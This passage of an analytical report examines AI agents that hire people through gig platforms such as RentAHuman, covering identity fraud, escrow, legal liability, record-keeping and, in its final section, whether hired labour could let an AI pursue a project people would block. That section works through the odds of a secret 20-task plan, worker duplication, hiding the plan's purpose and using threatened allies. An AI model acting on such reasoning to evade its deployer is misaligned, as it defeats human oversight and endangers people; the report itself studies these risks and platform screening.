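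Mehta and Deshkumar noted that RentAHuman profiles can carry identity badges. API Evangelist credits the site with more than 650,000 "verified humans" but doesn't explain what was verified. An AI employer should find out what a badge requires before paying more for a worker who has one.

Proof of personhood is the most direct answer to the problem of workers easily starting over under new identities. Friedman and Resnick proposed a version called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, which they explained using the analogy of a sealed envelope. The worker writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside. An intermediary checks her signature, confirms that she has never applied before, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the worker can then show to employers.

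Software can do the same with *blind signatures*. The intermediary learns that she has an identifier but not which one, though it might guess if she uses it immediately. Since she can't get a second identifier, she can't escape a bad record, and employers no longer have to distrust newcomers. The intermediary still needs a reliable way to recognise people who come back for another identifier, and some current schemes use iris scans for this.

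In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation. But the model doesn't allow for people who sell or lend their identifiers.

### The trade in verified accounts

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates the sale of accounts for Outlier, a site where people do paid tasks to train AI models. Outlier pays more in some countries than in others, so workers in low-paid countries want accounts registered in Europe or North America.

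A man with a Kenyan phone number asked one reporter, posing as a Spanish resident, to help him open an Outlier account. He would connect through an internet address in Spain, and the reporter would supply a phone number and photo identification. The man claimed to obtain ten accounts a day this way. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked for the identification, so they didn't test whether Outlier would have accepted the account.

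They also tried to buy an account from another seller. He asked for $70, then $30 for software to avoid detection, then $50 more. They stopped after paying $100 and never received the account. Outlier told them that every contributor has to pass identity verification and that it deactivates suspicious accounts as necessary. One account manager complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

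V can be no higher than the price of a replacement account. If a rejected courier can buy one with an equally good record for $25, a rejection costs her at most $25 in future work. The employer would then need to catch about 40% of fakes, compared with 62.5% when new names are free, so an identity check can help even if people can pay to get round it. Few sellers' prices can be trusted, though, and the risk of paying for nothing adds to the cost of coming back.

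Some of this trade takes place on RentAHuman itself. Mehta and Deshkumar classified eight of the 303 listings from February as credential and account fraud, at a median price of $13 per worker. Four more sought people to stand in for someone else, at a median of $60 an hour. An AI employer may be hiring from the same pool of workers that other requesters pay to defeat identity checks.

A market for accounts could give workers a reason to stay honest until they retire. In a model by the economist Steven Tadelis, which Friedman and Resnick mention, people can privately sell their names when they leave, and a clean record sells for more. But the buyer gets a record she didn't earn, which misleads her next employer.

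Organised groups can fake several parts of an identity at once. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes accounts the company banned for apparently helping people get remote jobs under false identities. The activity resembled schemes that others had linked to North Korea, though OpenAI couldn't confirm where the operators were. The operators used OpenAI's models to write CVs for invented applicants and to invent referees. They also wrote posts to recruit real people who would lend their identities for background checks or keep company laptops at home.

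These were long-term technology jobs, with far more money at stake than in a $40 errand. The scheme still shows why an AI employer shouldn't treat a document, a reference and a good profile as independent evidence, since one group may have arranged all three.

### When the verified person sends someone else

Even a perfect identity check at sign-up can't establish who does a later job. *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* describes how Andrew Losowsky, an editor at The Markup, encountered this problem while hiring an engineer. He knew someone at a company listed on one applicant's CV, and this contact recommended the applicant highly. The man on the video call said it felt freezing in his North Carolina town, where it was 82°F that day. Losowsky sent a screenshot to his contact, who replied that this was not the person they had employed.

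The reference was genuine but was for someone else. Losowsky found this out only when a person who knew the real employee saw the applicant's face.

Handing a job to someone else can also remove the incentive to do it honestly. AlgorithmWatch's reporters advertised for people to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, and one man replied that a Canadian account owner already gave him 50%. If a verified courier passed on the $40 errand at the reporters' rate, the substitute would get $16 for work that costs $25 in time and fares. He would lose money by doing it honestly, so he would take the job only if he meant to fake it or could do it for less than $16.

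Not every shared account is part of a fraud. A specialist told AlgorithmWatch that some delivery riders share accounts with undocumented migrants, sometimes for free, so that people without legal work can earn something. A substitute who delivers the parcel on time has done what the employer wanted. The substitution matters more if the job involves entering someone's home, requires a qualification, or involves carrying a $500 parcel.

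For those jobs, the employer can ask for a live selfie at the post office and another at the recipient's door, and compare both with the verified face. For ordinary errands, it could let the courier name a substitute in advance, as long as she remains responsible for the result. She then has no need to hide the arrangement, and because her own record is at stake, she has a reason to choose someone reliable.

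### An employer that can read every record

Losowsky received more than 400 applications within 12 hours and noticed repeated phone numbers, near-identical answers and matching CV designs. An AI employer could make the same comparisons across thousands of applicants in minutes. It could also share its list of rejected workers with other agents.

A shared list of rejected couriers gives cheats more to lose, but it also spreads employers' mistakes. If each employer wrongly rejects 5% of honest work and one rejection puts a courier on the list, 64% of honest couriers will be on it after 20 jobs. At GPT-6 Astra's 32% false-rejection rate on work photos, 69% would be on it after three jobs. Agents should share only rejections that a visit or a human review has confirmed, and give couriers a way to challenge them.

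For now, most workers have no track record. RentAHuman claimed 539,000 registered workers in February, but Mehta and Deshkumar's data include 295 filled places, about one for every 1,800 workers. With so little work available, few couriers can expect the five future errands that would make a record worth $60. Moving to another site would hardly have helped, since YeckehZaare found two smaller rivals nearly empty in both May and August.

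Existing records may also be false, because an approval shows only that an employer accepted the proof. In the earlier test, general models caught about 6% of the photos from the image generator that was hardest to detect. If such a model were the only check, a courier who used that generator to fake ten deliveries would have a 54% chance of getting all ten approved.

Other agents might then see her perfect record, check her less carefully and approve still more fakes. Most of the approvals behind her score would then rest on the same early mistake, even though the score would appear to combine the judgments of many employers. Agents running on the same model could also make that mistake separately. No documented case of this has turned up, but an employer can reduce the risk by judging the proof before it looks at the score.

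Agents that share a reputation score may also give too much work to the same people. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a market of AI workers and found that those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work when each could do many jobs at once. The effect should be weaker for errands, because a human courier can't run errands in two places at once, but agents that rank people by the same score will still contact the same few first.

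### Giving more weight to better checks

In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a score that takes into account how each job was checked. They designed it for AI agents that do software work, and they haven't tested it.

Each job adds an entry that records the task, the type of check, its result and its strength. An expert's attempt to break a program counts for more than an automated test. The system keeps a separate "card" for each kind of work. In one example, an agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate under automated tests. Another has completed only 50, but it has also done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate under expert review. The system ranks the second agent higher for a security audit, despite the first agent's much longer record.

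Weighting approvals by the strength of the check should work for human couriers too. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to measure strength, but the detection rate *d* and false rejection rate *r* provide a way. Suppose an employer wants to know whether a courier always works honestly or always fakes. Each approval multiplies the odds that she is honest by

(1 − r) / (1 − d).

If a check catches 90% of fakes and wrongly rejects 5% of honest work, one approval multiplies the odds that the worker is honest by 9.5. If it catches 6% of fakes and rejects no honest work, one approval multiplies them by only about 1.06, and matching the stronger check would take roughly 37 approvals. Even more may be needed, because a courier who uses the same image generator every time may fool the same model every time. A confirmed inspection should therefore count for much more than a long run of photos approved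 by similar software.

Separate reputation records for each kind of work carry over less well to hiring contractors. A good record of delivering parcels is no evidence that a worker can repair a pipe, but it may be some evidence that she is honest. An employer needs that evidence in a market where most people have completed few jobs or none. It could keep one record of a worker's honesty across all kinds of work and separate records of her skill at each.

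The proposal also uses a blockchain so that no single participant can delete evidence. This would stop a marketplace from hiding bad reviews, but a person needs more protection from a permanent record than a piece of software does. If a model wrongly flags a courier's delivery as fake, correcting the entry may not be enough, because other agents may already have copied the flag into their own lists.

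## When the worker has vanished: losses, replacements and legal claims

A courier who stops answering may have run off with the money, or she may be ill or have a dead phone. The AI employer usually can't tell which. Its loss depends mainly on how much money or property she was holding for the job.

If the whole $40 is in escrow, a courier who vanishes takes none of it, but some jobs can't start without money up front. The post office may require a $20 customs charge before it hands over the parcel, and the courier may not have $20 to spare. Other errands require a train fare or money for groceries.

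She may also want an advance because she doesn't trust the employer. With the earlier figures, an honest courier expects $38 for $25 worth of effort, so she will turn the job down if she thinks there is less than about a two in three chance that an unknown program will pay. Escrow solves this problem if she trusts whoever holds the money, but she still needs money for the train ticket before she starts.

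An advance can easily be worth more to a worker than the job. A one-off courier gains an average of $13 by delivering the parcel honestly and $20 by keeping the money advanced for customs.

### What a completed job costs

Suppose the employer advances a share *a* of the payment *w*, and each worker finishes with probability *q*. When one disappears, the employer loses the advance, gets the rest back from escrow and hires someone else. With q = 0.7, ten hires produce seven completed jobs and three disappearances on average, or 3/7 of a disappearance for each completed job. In general the ratio is (1 − q)/q, so a completed job costs on average

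w + a·w·(1 − q)/q.

Nobody seems to have published completion rates for AI employers, so the values of q below are guesses.

| Chance that a worker finishes | All $40 in escrow | Half in advance | All in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $40 | $42.22 | $44.44 |
| 70% | $40 | $48.57 | $57.14 |
| 50% | $40 | $60 | $80 |

The advance probably also changes q. If 90% of workers finish under escrow but only 50% finish when they get all the money first, the cost doubles from $40 to $80. An advance can also have the opposite effect, because paying the fare upfront lets people who couldn't otherwise afford to travel take the job.

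Each disappearance also causes delay. If the delay from a failed attempt loses the deployer $15, it adds $6.43 to the average cost of a completed job at q = 0.7, even under escrow. The formula also assumes that the employer can keep trying. If there is only time to send two couriers before the post office returns a parcel, both will fail in 9% of cases and the parcel will go back to the sender, however much the employer is willing to pay.

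### Losing less and replacing workers faster

An employer can limit its loss by dividing a long job into stages. Cad Crowd's *How escrow works for fixed-rate jobs* says that clients on the design platform can fund either the whole contract or one milestone. If an AI employer divides a $200 job into five equal stages and pays for each in advance, a worker who leaves takes at most $40 for work she hasn't done. The employer should still pay for the last stage on completion, because she has no later payment to lose by leaving.

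Splitting a job into stages helps only if the finished part is useful without the rest. Photographs of forty shop fronts are useful even if the worker never photographs the other sixty. But if a worker collects a parcel and never delivers it, the employer is worse off than if it were still at the post office.

For purchases, the employer can pay the shop and have the worker pick up the goods. *Agent payment protocols* are rules that let software buy things on someone's behalf. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes one, ACP, whose payment tokens expire and work only for a given merchant, amount, currency and checkout session, so a worker can't spend them elsewhere. But many counters and market stalls can't take this kind of payment, and the worker can still keep the goods.

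Keeping a reserve worker on standby saves time if the first one disappears. When each worker has a 70% chance of finishing (q = 0.7), a $5 standby fee is worth paying if a disappearance would otherwise cause a delay costing more than about $17. For a photo, the employer could instead hire two people at once, which gives a 91% chance that at least one finishes, at an average cost of $56 under escrow. The 91% figure assumes that the two fail for unrelated reasons. If the post office is shut, or will release the parcel only to someone with written authorisation, the second worker will fail too.

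RentAHuman automatically rejects the remaining applicants once every place on a listing is full. An agent that needs a backup worker should therefore list two places and leave one open, or keep talking to a second applicant outside the listing.

The employer also needs a deadline after which the job goes to someone else. RentAHuman lets an agent reactivate an ordinary listing and can notify the agent's software of new messages and booking changes. But it turns these notices off after ten consecutive delivery failures, so the agent should also check the job's status directly. The agent shouldn't assume a worker has quit after an hour's silence, because the site sends each person at most one notification email every four hours.

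Before sending a replacement, the employer should tell the first courier that she has lost the job. Otherwise, both may turn up at the counter and expect $40. The listing should state the deadline and what happens to partial work. Under the freelancing site PeoplePerHour's *Money Protection Guarantee*, a client can ask for the escrowed money back if the freelancer misses the agreed deadline. If the client cancels for another reason, the freelancer may be entitled to some payment.

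Some losses aren't worth trying to recover. If the deployer's time costs $30 an hour, spending more than 40 minutes to recover $20 loses money even when success is certain. The agent can instead report the worker to the platform at almost no cost. But it shouldn't keep replacing workers indefinitely. The wallet controls that API Evangelist lists for RentAHuman include spending caps, alerts and automatic top-ups, so a deployer can stop repeated losses of advances. Adding a cap on each job would help, since one failed job could otherwise use up the whole budget.

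### When the worker has the parcel

Goods and documents are harder to protect than wages. According to Financial Express, jobs on RentAHuman include collecting packages that require identification, signing documents and recovering equipment from offices that are about to close. The article, published in RentAHuman's early weeks, found no mention of insurance on the RentAHuman website.

If one courier in 50 keeps a $500 parcel, the average loss is $10 per delivery. At one in 20 it is $25, more than half the courier's pay. A thief may get only $250 for the contents, half of what the owner loses. The gap is wider for documents. A stranger's signed contract is worth nothing to most couriers, so carelessness is a bigger danger than theft, but replacing the contract might delay a house sale by a month.

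Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, distinguish two kinds of job in the reverse case, where a person hires an AI agent. Escrow is enough when only the agent's fee is at stake. But when the customer has to hand over other money before anyone can check the result, they can lose that money while the fee is still in escrow. For these jobs, they propose cover from an underwriter, a party that accepts a risk for a price and may require the agent to put up collateral.

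The same reasoning applies to a courier with a parcel. At a theft rate of one in 50, an insurer would need $10 per delivery to cover claims. Adding 50% for expenses and profit would bring the premium to $15 on a $40 errand. The insurer would also have to guess the theft rate, since there are no published loss figures for this work. And it would want proof that the courier received the parcel and that the recipient did not.

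Hua and colleagues expect people to delegate only low-stakes tasks when they can't limit the possible loss, and an AI employer would be sensible to do the same. A tracked service from an established carrier may cost less than hiring a stranger and buying insurance. If the job requires a local worker, the deployer can authorise her to collect only one named item on one day, and can exclude passports, master keys and irreplaceable papers from such jobs.

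### Who made the contract?

Suppose the courier has kept the parcel and the deployer wants to sue. Since the AI agent isn't a legal person, a JURIST commentary names the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform as possible parties to the contract in its place, but treats the question as unresolved. Existing law gives more of an answer for the contract itself.

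In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. An electronic agent is a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, similarly recognises contracts between a person and an electronic agent. Somebody still has to identify the person behind the program.

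The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 5, a contract doesn't lose its validity merely because no human reviewed the automated system's actions. Under article 7, those actions are attributed according to any procedure the parties agreed on, which can include the rules of a platform they both joined. If they agreed on none, an action is "attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose".

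The guide lists facts that help identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user doesn't need to have known about each step. In the parcel job, these facts point to the deployer, who asked for the parcel, set the budget and gets the benefit. The developer may have sold the same software to thousands of people, and the platform only lists the job and holds the money.

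The Model Law leaves ordinary agency law in place. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, so software can't be one. But an employee who runs the software for a company can be, and agency law then determines whether her use of it binds the company.

A deployer might object that the AI agent exceeded its instructions, for example by offering $60 when it was allowed to offer only $40. Under article 7, an unexpected result isn't enough to deny attribution, and the guide starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. Article 8, which countries can leave out, provides a narrow exception. The worker can't rely on the offer if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the worker knew, or should have known, that the deployer didn't expect it. An offer of $4,000 to collect a parcel might meet that test, but an offer of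 $60 would not, since a courier has no way to know it was a mistake.

The deployer can normally sue the worker for breach of contract, and the worker can sue the deployer for her pay. Article 10 stops a deployer from escaping an obligation merely by blaming the software. If the parcel belongs to the recipient, she may also have a claim against the courier. Keeping somebody else's parcel is a crime in most countries, and reporting it is free, although the police may not give one parcel much attention.

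The Model Law is a template and has force only where a country enacts it. Contract terms could cover some of the same issues sooner. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted some for the European Law Institute in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the institute had not approved their May draft. There also seems to be no reported court case between a deployer and a worker hired by an AI agent.

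A more practical problem for the worker is finding the person to sue. RentAHuman lets an agent register itself with a name and an email address, without linking to a human operator. The agent gets a cryptographic identity that nobody else can imitate, which can show that the same key posted two jobs but not who owns the key. One installation can also create several identities. Even if a court could attribute every message to the deployer, the worker might not know where to send the claim. The deployer may have the same trouble finding a courier who used a borrowed account.

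A worker who is sued might also claim that she was an employee and ask for the minimum wage. Courts disagree about gig workers, according to JURIST. The UK Supreme Court gave Uber drivers the right to a minimum wage in 2021, but an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. The worker's argument is stronger if the agent dictated every step of the job, though a single errand makes a weaker case than months of driving.

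### Can the payment be reversed?

Money is much easier to recover before the worker receives it. RentAHuman accepts cards and a dollar-linked cryptocurrency, or *stablecoin*. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that the platform pays workers through cryptocurrency, the payment company Stripe or platform credits. The table shows what usually happens, though the details depend on the platform's terms and the card network's rules.

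| Payment | Before the worker gets it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card, into escrow | The platform can refund it | The deployer can ask the bank for a chargeback |
| Stablecoin, into escrow | It comes back only if the escrow's rules allow | The worker would have to return it |
| Card, to a shop | The shop can cancel the order | A chargeback is possible if the shop didn't supply the goods |
| Stablecoin, straight to the worker | There is no such stage | The worker would have to return it |

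In a *chargeback*, the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the business that charged the card. For an escrowed job, that business is normally the platform or a payment company acting for it, not the courier. If the platform has already paid the courier, it bears the loss and could close the deployer's account. A chargeback against a shop won't help if the shop supplied the groceries and the courier kept them.

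Once a blockchain has confirmed a stablecoin transfer, neither the sender nor a bank can cancel it. Some issuers can freeze tokens, usually in response to a legal order, but a $40 dispute is unlikely to lead to one. Workers may prefer this finality because a dishonest deployer who pays by card could accept a delivery and then dispute the charge, claiming that nobody came.

Suing the platform instead may not be practical. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service*, for example, require users in the United States and Canada to arbitrate most claims against the company individually. A platform's own refund process is therefore usually the best option, if the employer uses it before the escrow pays out.

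### Is a $40 claim worth bringing?

Small-claims courts let people sue for modest sums without a lawyer, but suing still costs a lot compared with the price of an errand. We assume a $30 filing fee, $20 to deliver the papers and three hours of the deployer's time at $30 an hour, for a total of $140. We also assume an 80% chance of winning and a 50% chance that a losing worker actually pays the loss and the $50 in fees. These numbers are all guesses, and fees vary widely by location.

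The deployer then has a 40% chance of getting $90 back, which is worth $36 on average. Suing over $40 therefore loses an average of $104. Suing breaks even when the worker has taken about $300, so it could be worthwhile over a stolen $500 parcel.

An AI agent could draft the papers and organise the evidence. If that cuts the deployer's own time to half an hour, the break-even point falls to about $113. The $40 claim would still lose money even if the drafting were free and the deployer spent no time on it, because the fees alone exceed the $36.

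A deployer in Toronto who wants to sue a courier in Porto also has to work out which court can hear the case, deliver papers abroad and perhaps have them translated. If she wins in Toronto, she may need a Portuguese court to enforce the judgment. With another $300 in costs that she can't recover, and half the chance of collecting, the break-even loss rises to about $2,150. The European Union's simplified written procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000 should make suing cheaper for a deployer in Berlin, but it doesn't help the one in Toronto.

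An unpaid worker has the same financial reason not to sue, and she may have to find the deployer first. For ordinary errands, the courts are of little use to either of them.

### Linking the payment to the instruction

When a claim is worth bringing, the records the deployer needs may not be linked to each other. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The agent company has the instruction, the shop has the order and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

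When an agent hires people, the logs may not link a payment to a particular task or to the deployer's permission. For example, the platform's log may show a $20 advance to a courier, and the deployer's log may show an instruction to fetch a parcel. Neither shows whether the deployer allowed advances, and if the agent was running 30 errands that day, neither shows which one the $20 was for.

Luitel proposes a *task reference*, a random identifier that every company involved stores with its own record of the job. The identifier points to a signed record of who approved the task, which agent received it and what limits applied, but it gives no permission by itself. The seller checks those limits before each purchase, and everyone keeps records in a form that reveals later changes.

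Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does part of this. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains how version 0.2 works when the user isn't present. The user first approves an "open mandate" that sets the limits. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs "closed mandates" for that exact purchase. These contain a hash of the checkout that the seller signed, so the hash wouldn't match if anyone tried to use the approval for a different purchase. The seller and the payment processor then return receipts tied to the mandates.

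But valid signatures don't show that the agent had good reasons for the payment. If the limit is $100 and a courier tells the agent that a $20 customs charge is $80, the agent could sign a valid mandate for $80. A mandate doesn't protect the messages and data that lead up to it, as Aviv and colleagues note, so someone has to keep those as well.

AP2 also records purchases, not whether a courier arrived. Luitel adds that AP2 doesn't determine who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. Aviv and colleagues couldn't find a complete public deployment to study, so they built one. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. For now, deployers who want such a chain have to assemble it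 themselves.

For each job, the AI employer should save:

- the deployer's instruction in its original words, and the limits on price, advances and deadlines that the agent derived from it
- the listing as the worker saw it, the name of the contracting party, the platform's terms on that day and the worker's acceptance
- the worker's account and payment details, and what the platform had verified about her
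- every message, including the ones that led to a change in price or an advance
- the amount, recipient and purpose of each payment, with the escrow or transaction number
- for entrusted goods, proof of their value and a receipt in which the worker confirms that she has them and must hand them over
- the missed deadline, the reminders and the cost of the replacement, which the deployer may be able to claim

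The same task reference should appear in all of these, including the listing and the messages to the worker, so that the platform's copy contains it too.

The deployer should keep a copy of the records where the agent can't change it. RentAHuman warns that an agent that loses its private key loses access to every listing and conversation tied to that identity. The site's event notices are also weaker evidence than they look, because the site signs them with a secret that the employer also knows. The employer can use the signature to check that a notice is genuine, but can't use it to prove this to a court, since the employer could have produced the same signature. In a serious dispute, the deployer should ask the platform for its own records.

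## Does unreliable hired labour limit what an AI could do in the world?

The AI employers described so far had ordinary goals, such as getting a parcel or having a pipe repaired. Some writers on catastrophic risk worry about an AI with a goal that people would try to block. They argue that it wouldn't need a body, because it could get people to act for it. But if hired workers cheat, disappear and misunderstand, a plan that depends on dozens of them may fail. Nobody seems to have documented an AI completing a long physical project through hired strangers against its deployer's wishes, so both sides rely on marketplace data, arithmetic and reasoning about incentives.

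### What the argument needs

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) considers whether AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it. It estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Karnofsky responds to the objection that AIs have no bodies by arguing that they could "recruit human allies", operate equipment remotely and earn money. He adds in a footnote that AIs could make purchases and contracts themselves "with humans willing to make deals with them". He calls the appendix that develops these ideas "necessarily speculative".

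*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that closing off one route would make no difference in the long run to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. On this view, the AI "would just find some other channel that wasn't locked down", for example by founding a religion or buying robots.

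Paying strangers for errands is only one of the routes these writers have in mind, and Karnofsky puts more weight on allies won by deception, threats or promises. As an argument about hired labour alone, it needs five premises:

- The AI can find people willing to do the tasks.
- It can tell whether they did them.
- It can make honest work pay better than cheating.
- The finished tasks add up to the whole project.
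- Nobody stops it.

Finding willing people looks easy. RentAHuman had about 100 or more applications for each filled place in February 2026, and suspicious listings attracted applicants too. Mehta and Deshkumar found 79 applications for a listing seeking help with the one-time passwords that protect accounts. But people who apply don't necessarily do the work, as the early parcel listing showed.

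Workers also don't have to approve of the project, because they may never learn about it. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a job listing shows only the immediate instruction. A request to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours looks innocent no matter how the answer will be used.

Checking the work and giving workers a reason to be honest are both hard, since AI models approve some bad photos of the work and a one-off worker has little to lose by cheating. But if the employer notices a failure, it can hire someone else and the project can continue. Unnoticed failures do more damage because later tasks depend on the faulty work.

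### Twenty tasks in a row

Suppose an agent wants to open a small shop in a distant city using only hired strangers. One collects the keys, another measures the rooms, and a third buys shelves to fit the measurements. There are 20 such tasks, all of them have to succeed, and each has a 5% chance of failing without the agent noticing. The chance that the whole project works is

0.95²⁰ = 36%.

The 5% figure is a plausible guess. If 23% of submissions were false and the checker had the error rates that GPT-6 Astra showed on work photos, about 5% of approved jobs would be bad. If the same share of submissions were fakes from the hardest-to-detect image generator, models would catch about 6% of them. About 22% of approved jobs would then be bad, and the project would succeed less than 1% of the time.

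Money can buy a way round this. If two people do each task, their failures are independent and one success is enough, a task fails only when both workers fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The project then succeeds with probability

0.9975²⁰ = 95%.

At $40 a task, the second set of workers costs another $800, which is little for a project of any importance.

But failures often share a cause. If the agent writes down the wrong address, both workers will go there, and a model fooled by one bad photo may be fooled by a similar one. Suppose a fifth of each worker's failures have a cause that affects both. Then 1% of tasks fail for the shared reason and another 0.16% fail because both workers fail separately, so the project succeeds 79% of the time. Shared causes also weaken Karnofsky's point about numbers, at least for supervision, because a hundred million copies of one AI may all overlook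 the same mistake.

One success isn't always enough, either. If the agent hires two people to build the same shelves, the spare set does no harm, but if two people report different widths for a room, the agent doesn't know which to believe. It can hire a third person when they disagree and accept the majority answer. This takes an average of about 2.1 workers per task and, if all failures are independent, gives the project an 86% chance of success even when wrong answers always match.

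Other tasks can't be duplicated at all:

- Only one person can collect the only set of keys.
- A particular official will hold one meeting about the permit.
- A second electrician who rewires the same fuse board may undo the first one's work.
- A worker who breaks an irreplaceable part leaves nothing for anyone else to try with.

If five of the 20 tasks are like this, the chance of success with independent failures drops from 95% to 75%.

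On the other hand, the calculation may exaggerate how fragile a chain is, because later tasks also expose failures in earlier ones. For example, the person sent to measure the rooms will report that she has no keys. If four fifths of the unnoticed failures are discovered at the next task, in time to repair them, the effective failure rate is 1% and even a single set of workers succeeds 82% of the time. An agent may also be able to start again. Five independent attempts at a project, each with a 36% chance of success, give an 89% chance that at least one works.

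For something like a shop, unreliable workers mostly add cost and delay. The agent Luna set up and ran a real shop, though it had Andon Labs' money and people to support it.

### Friction and waiting

Sceptics doubt that a large project would ever be a tidy list of tasks. *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively objects that his account seems to leave out geopolitics and the likely messiness of events.

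One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects delay because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time. Waymo has working driverless cars, the speaker says, but will still need years to replace most taxis. Replacing people in general would require humanoid robots, which the speaker thinks are nowhere near good enough.

If that is right, an AI would depend on human labour for years. People could use this dependence to slow it down or stop it, and the reliability of hired workers would matter for longer. But delays don't help much against an AI that can wait. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, the AIs mostly behave well while people, for their own profit, build more of them and put them in charge of companies and robots, so the AIs would need few hired strangers.

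### An employer that has to hide

The shop can advertise for workers openly, but when an AI hires for a project that people would stop if they knew about it, every worker is a possible witness. Hiring two people for each task makes the work more reliable but also doubles the number of possible witnesses.

Suppose each worker independently has some chance of giving the project away, and one disclosure ends it. The table shows how often all 20 tasks succeed and nobody gives the project away. The chances of disclosure are guesses.

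| Workers per task | Nobody could give it away | 2% chance per worker | 10% chance per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 24% | 4% |
| Two, independent failures | 95% | 42% | 1% |
| Two, a fifth of failures share a cause | 79% | 35% | 1% |

Once each worker has more than about a 5% chance of exposing the project, duplication makes success less likely, even if failures are independent. The AI can lower that chance by telling each worker less, but a worker who doesn't know the purpose is less able to notice a mistake in her instructions or deal with a surprise.

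Secrecy also weakens most of the remedies for cheating. The employer would have to reveal the job to an adjudicator in an escrow dispute, or to a court in a lawsuit. Identity checks and public reviews leave records of who worked for whom, and using an inspector adds another witness. If the employer can't damage a courier's public record, she may have no future work to lose, so the employer has to catch faked work much more often to deter her. A worker who realises that her employer can't complain to anyone may keep whatever it entrusted to her, or demand more money to stay quiet.

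The allies Karnofsky describes would be more reliable than couriers. Someone who shares the AI's aims, or expects years of benefits from it, has much more to lose by cheating and needs less checking. A threat can also make a person comply without a court. But an ally who knows the plan can reveal far more than a courier who knows about one errand, and a person under threat has a reason to go to the police. An ally who is promised good treatment after the AI has won also has to trust the AI to keep its promise, since there is no equivalent of escrow to guarantee it.

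A better reply is that the AI needs to hide only its purpose. If each task looks lawful, the AI can act through an ordinary company that has escrow, good reviews and paid inspectors, and that can sue a worker who steals. The need for secrecy then limits the AI only where a single task would alarm someone or the pattern of tasks reveals the purpose. The deployer may be best placed to see that pattern, since the AI spends the deployer's money on every task.

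Whether hired labour is a serious obstacle therefore depends on the kind of AI. It looks like a large one for an agent with today's checking abilities and a secret that workers would recognise. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a system that would plan around unreliable workers or use something else, and data from a marketplace for $25 tasks can't show that they are wrong.

### Who would be liable

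Fear of prosecution could make people more careful about the jobs they accept. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) examines five scenarios in which an AI agent organises a crime through hired workers. He considers, mostly under English law, whether the user, the AI, its developer and the worker would be criminally liable in each.

Only one of the 20 combinations has a clearly liable party, the user who deliberately tells the agent to commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in nine there is none. Five of those nine concern the AI itself, which isn't a legal person, so only four involve people or companies. Krook devised the scenarios, so the counts don't show how often real crimes would go unpunished.

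In all five, the worker's liability depends on what she knows. Under English law, someone who commits a criminal act for another person without knowing the relevant facts is an *innocent agent* and isn't convicted. Krook thinks a worker who suspects something and avoids asking may not have this protection. If the user is hidden, the worker is the only identifiable human involved, so the police have a strong incentive to find a way to hold her responsible.

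He proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for users and workers where the risks are common knowledge. This would give workers a reason to refuse suspicious jobs, but it would also deter some of them from lawful ones. A courier can't investigate the purpose of every parcel, and she would have little reason to suspect an AI that hides its purpose well.

Krook also discusses tying each AI agent's actions to a human user, which would put more of the burden on the person with the most control. RentAHuman doesn't currently require this. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* reports that RentAHuman had not answered a request for comment on Krook's paper before publication.

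### Screening tasks before anyone does them

Better verification helps harmful employers as well as lawful ones. If a signed photo or a more accurate checker cuts unnoticed failures from 5% to 1% of tasks, the chance of completing a 20-task project rises from 36% to 82%, whether or not the project is lawful. Remedies that need an accountable person, such as human dispute reviews and legal claims, are more useful to employers with nothing to hide. A platform could offer its own inspections only to employers whose deployer it has identified, although people can buy or borrow identities.

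The platform can also screen the tasks themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to detect warning signs such as requests to create accounts, demands for confidentiality, and contact outside the platform. Among the 303 listings from February, the rules flagged 52, and the researchers had judged all but one of these abusive. The rule for listings with many places at a low price flagged the most, 35, including the one false positive.

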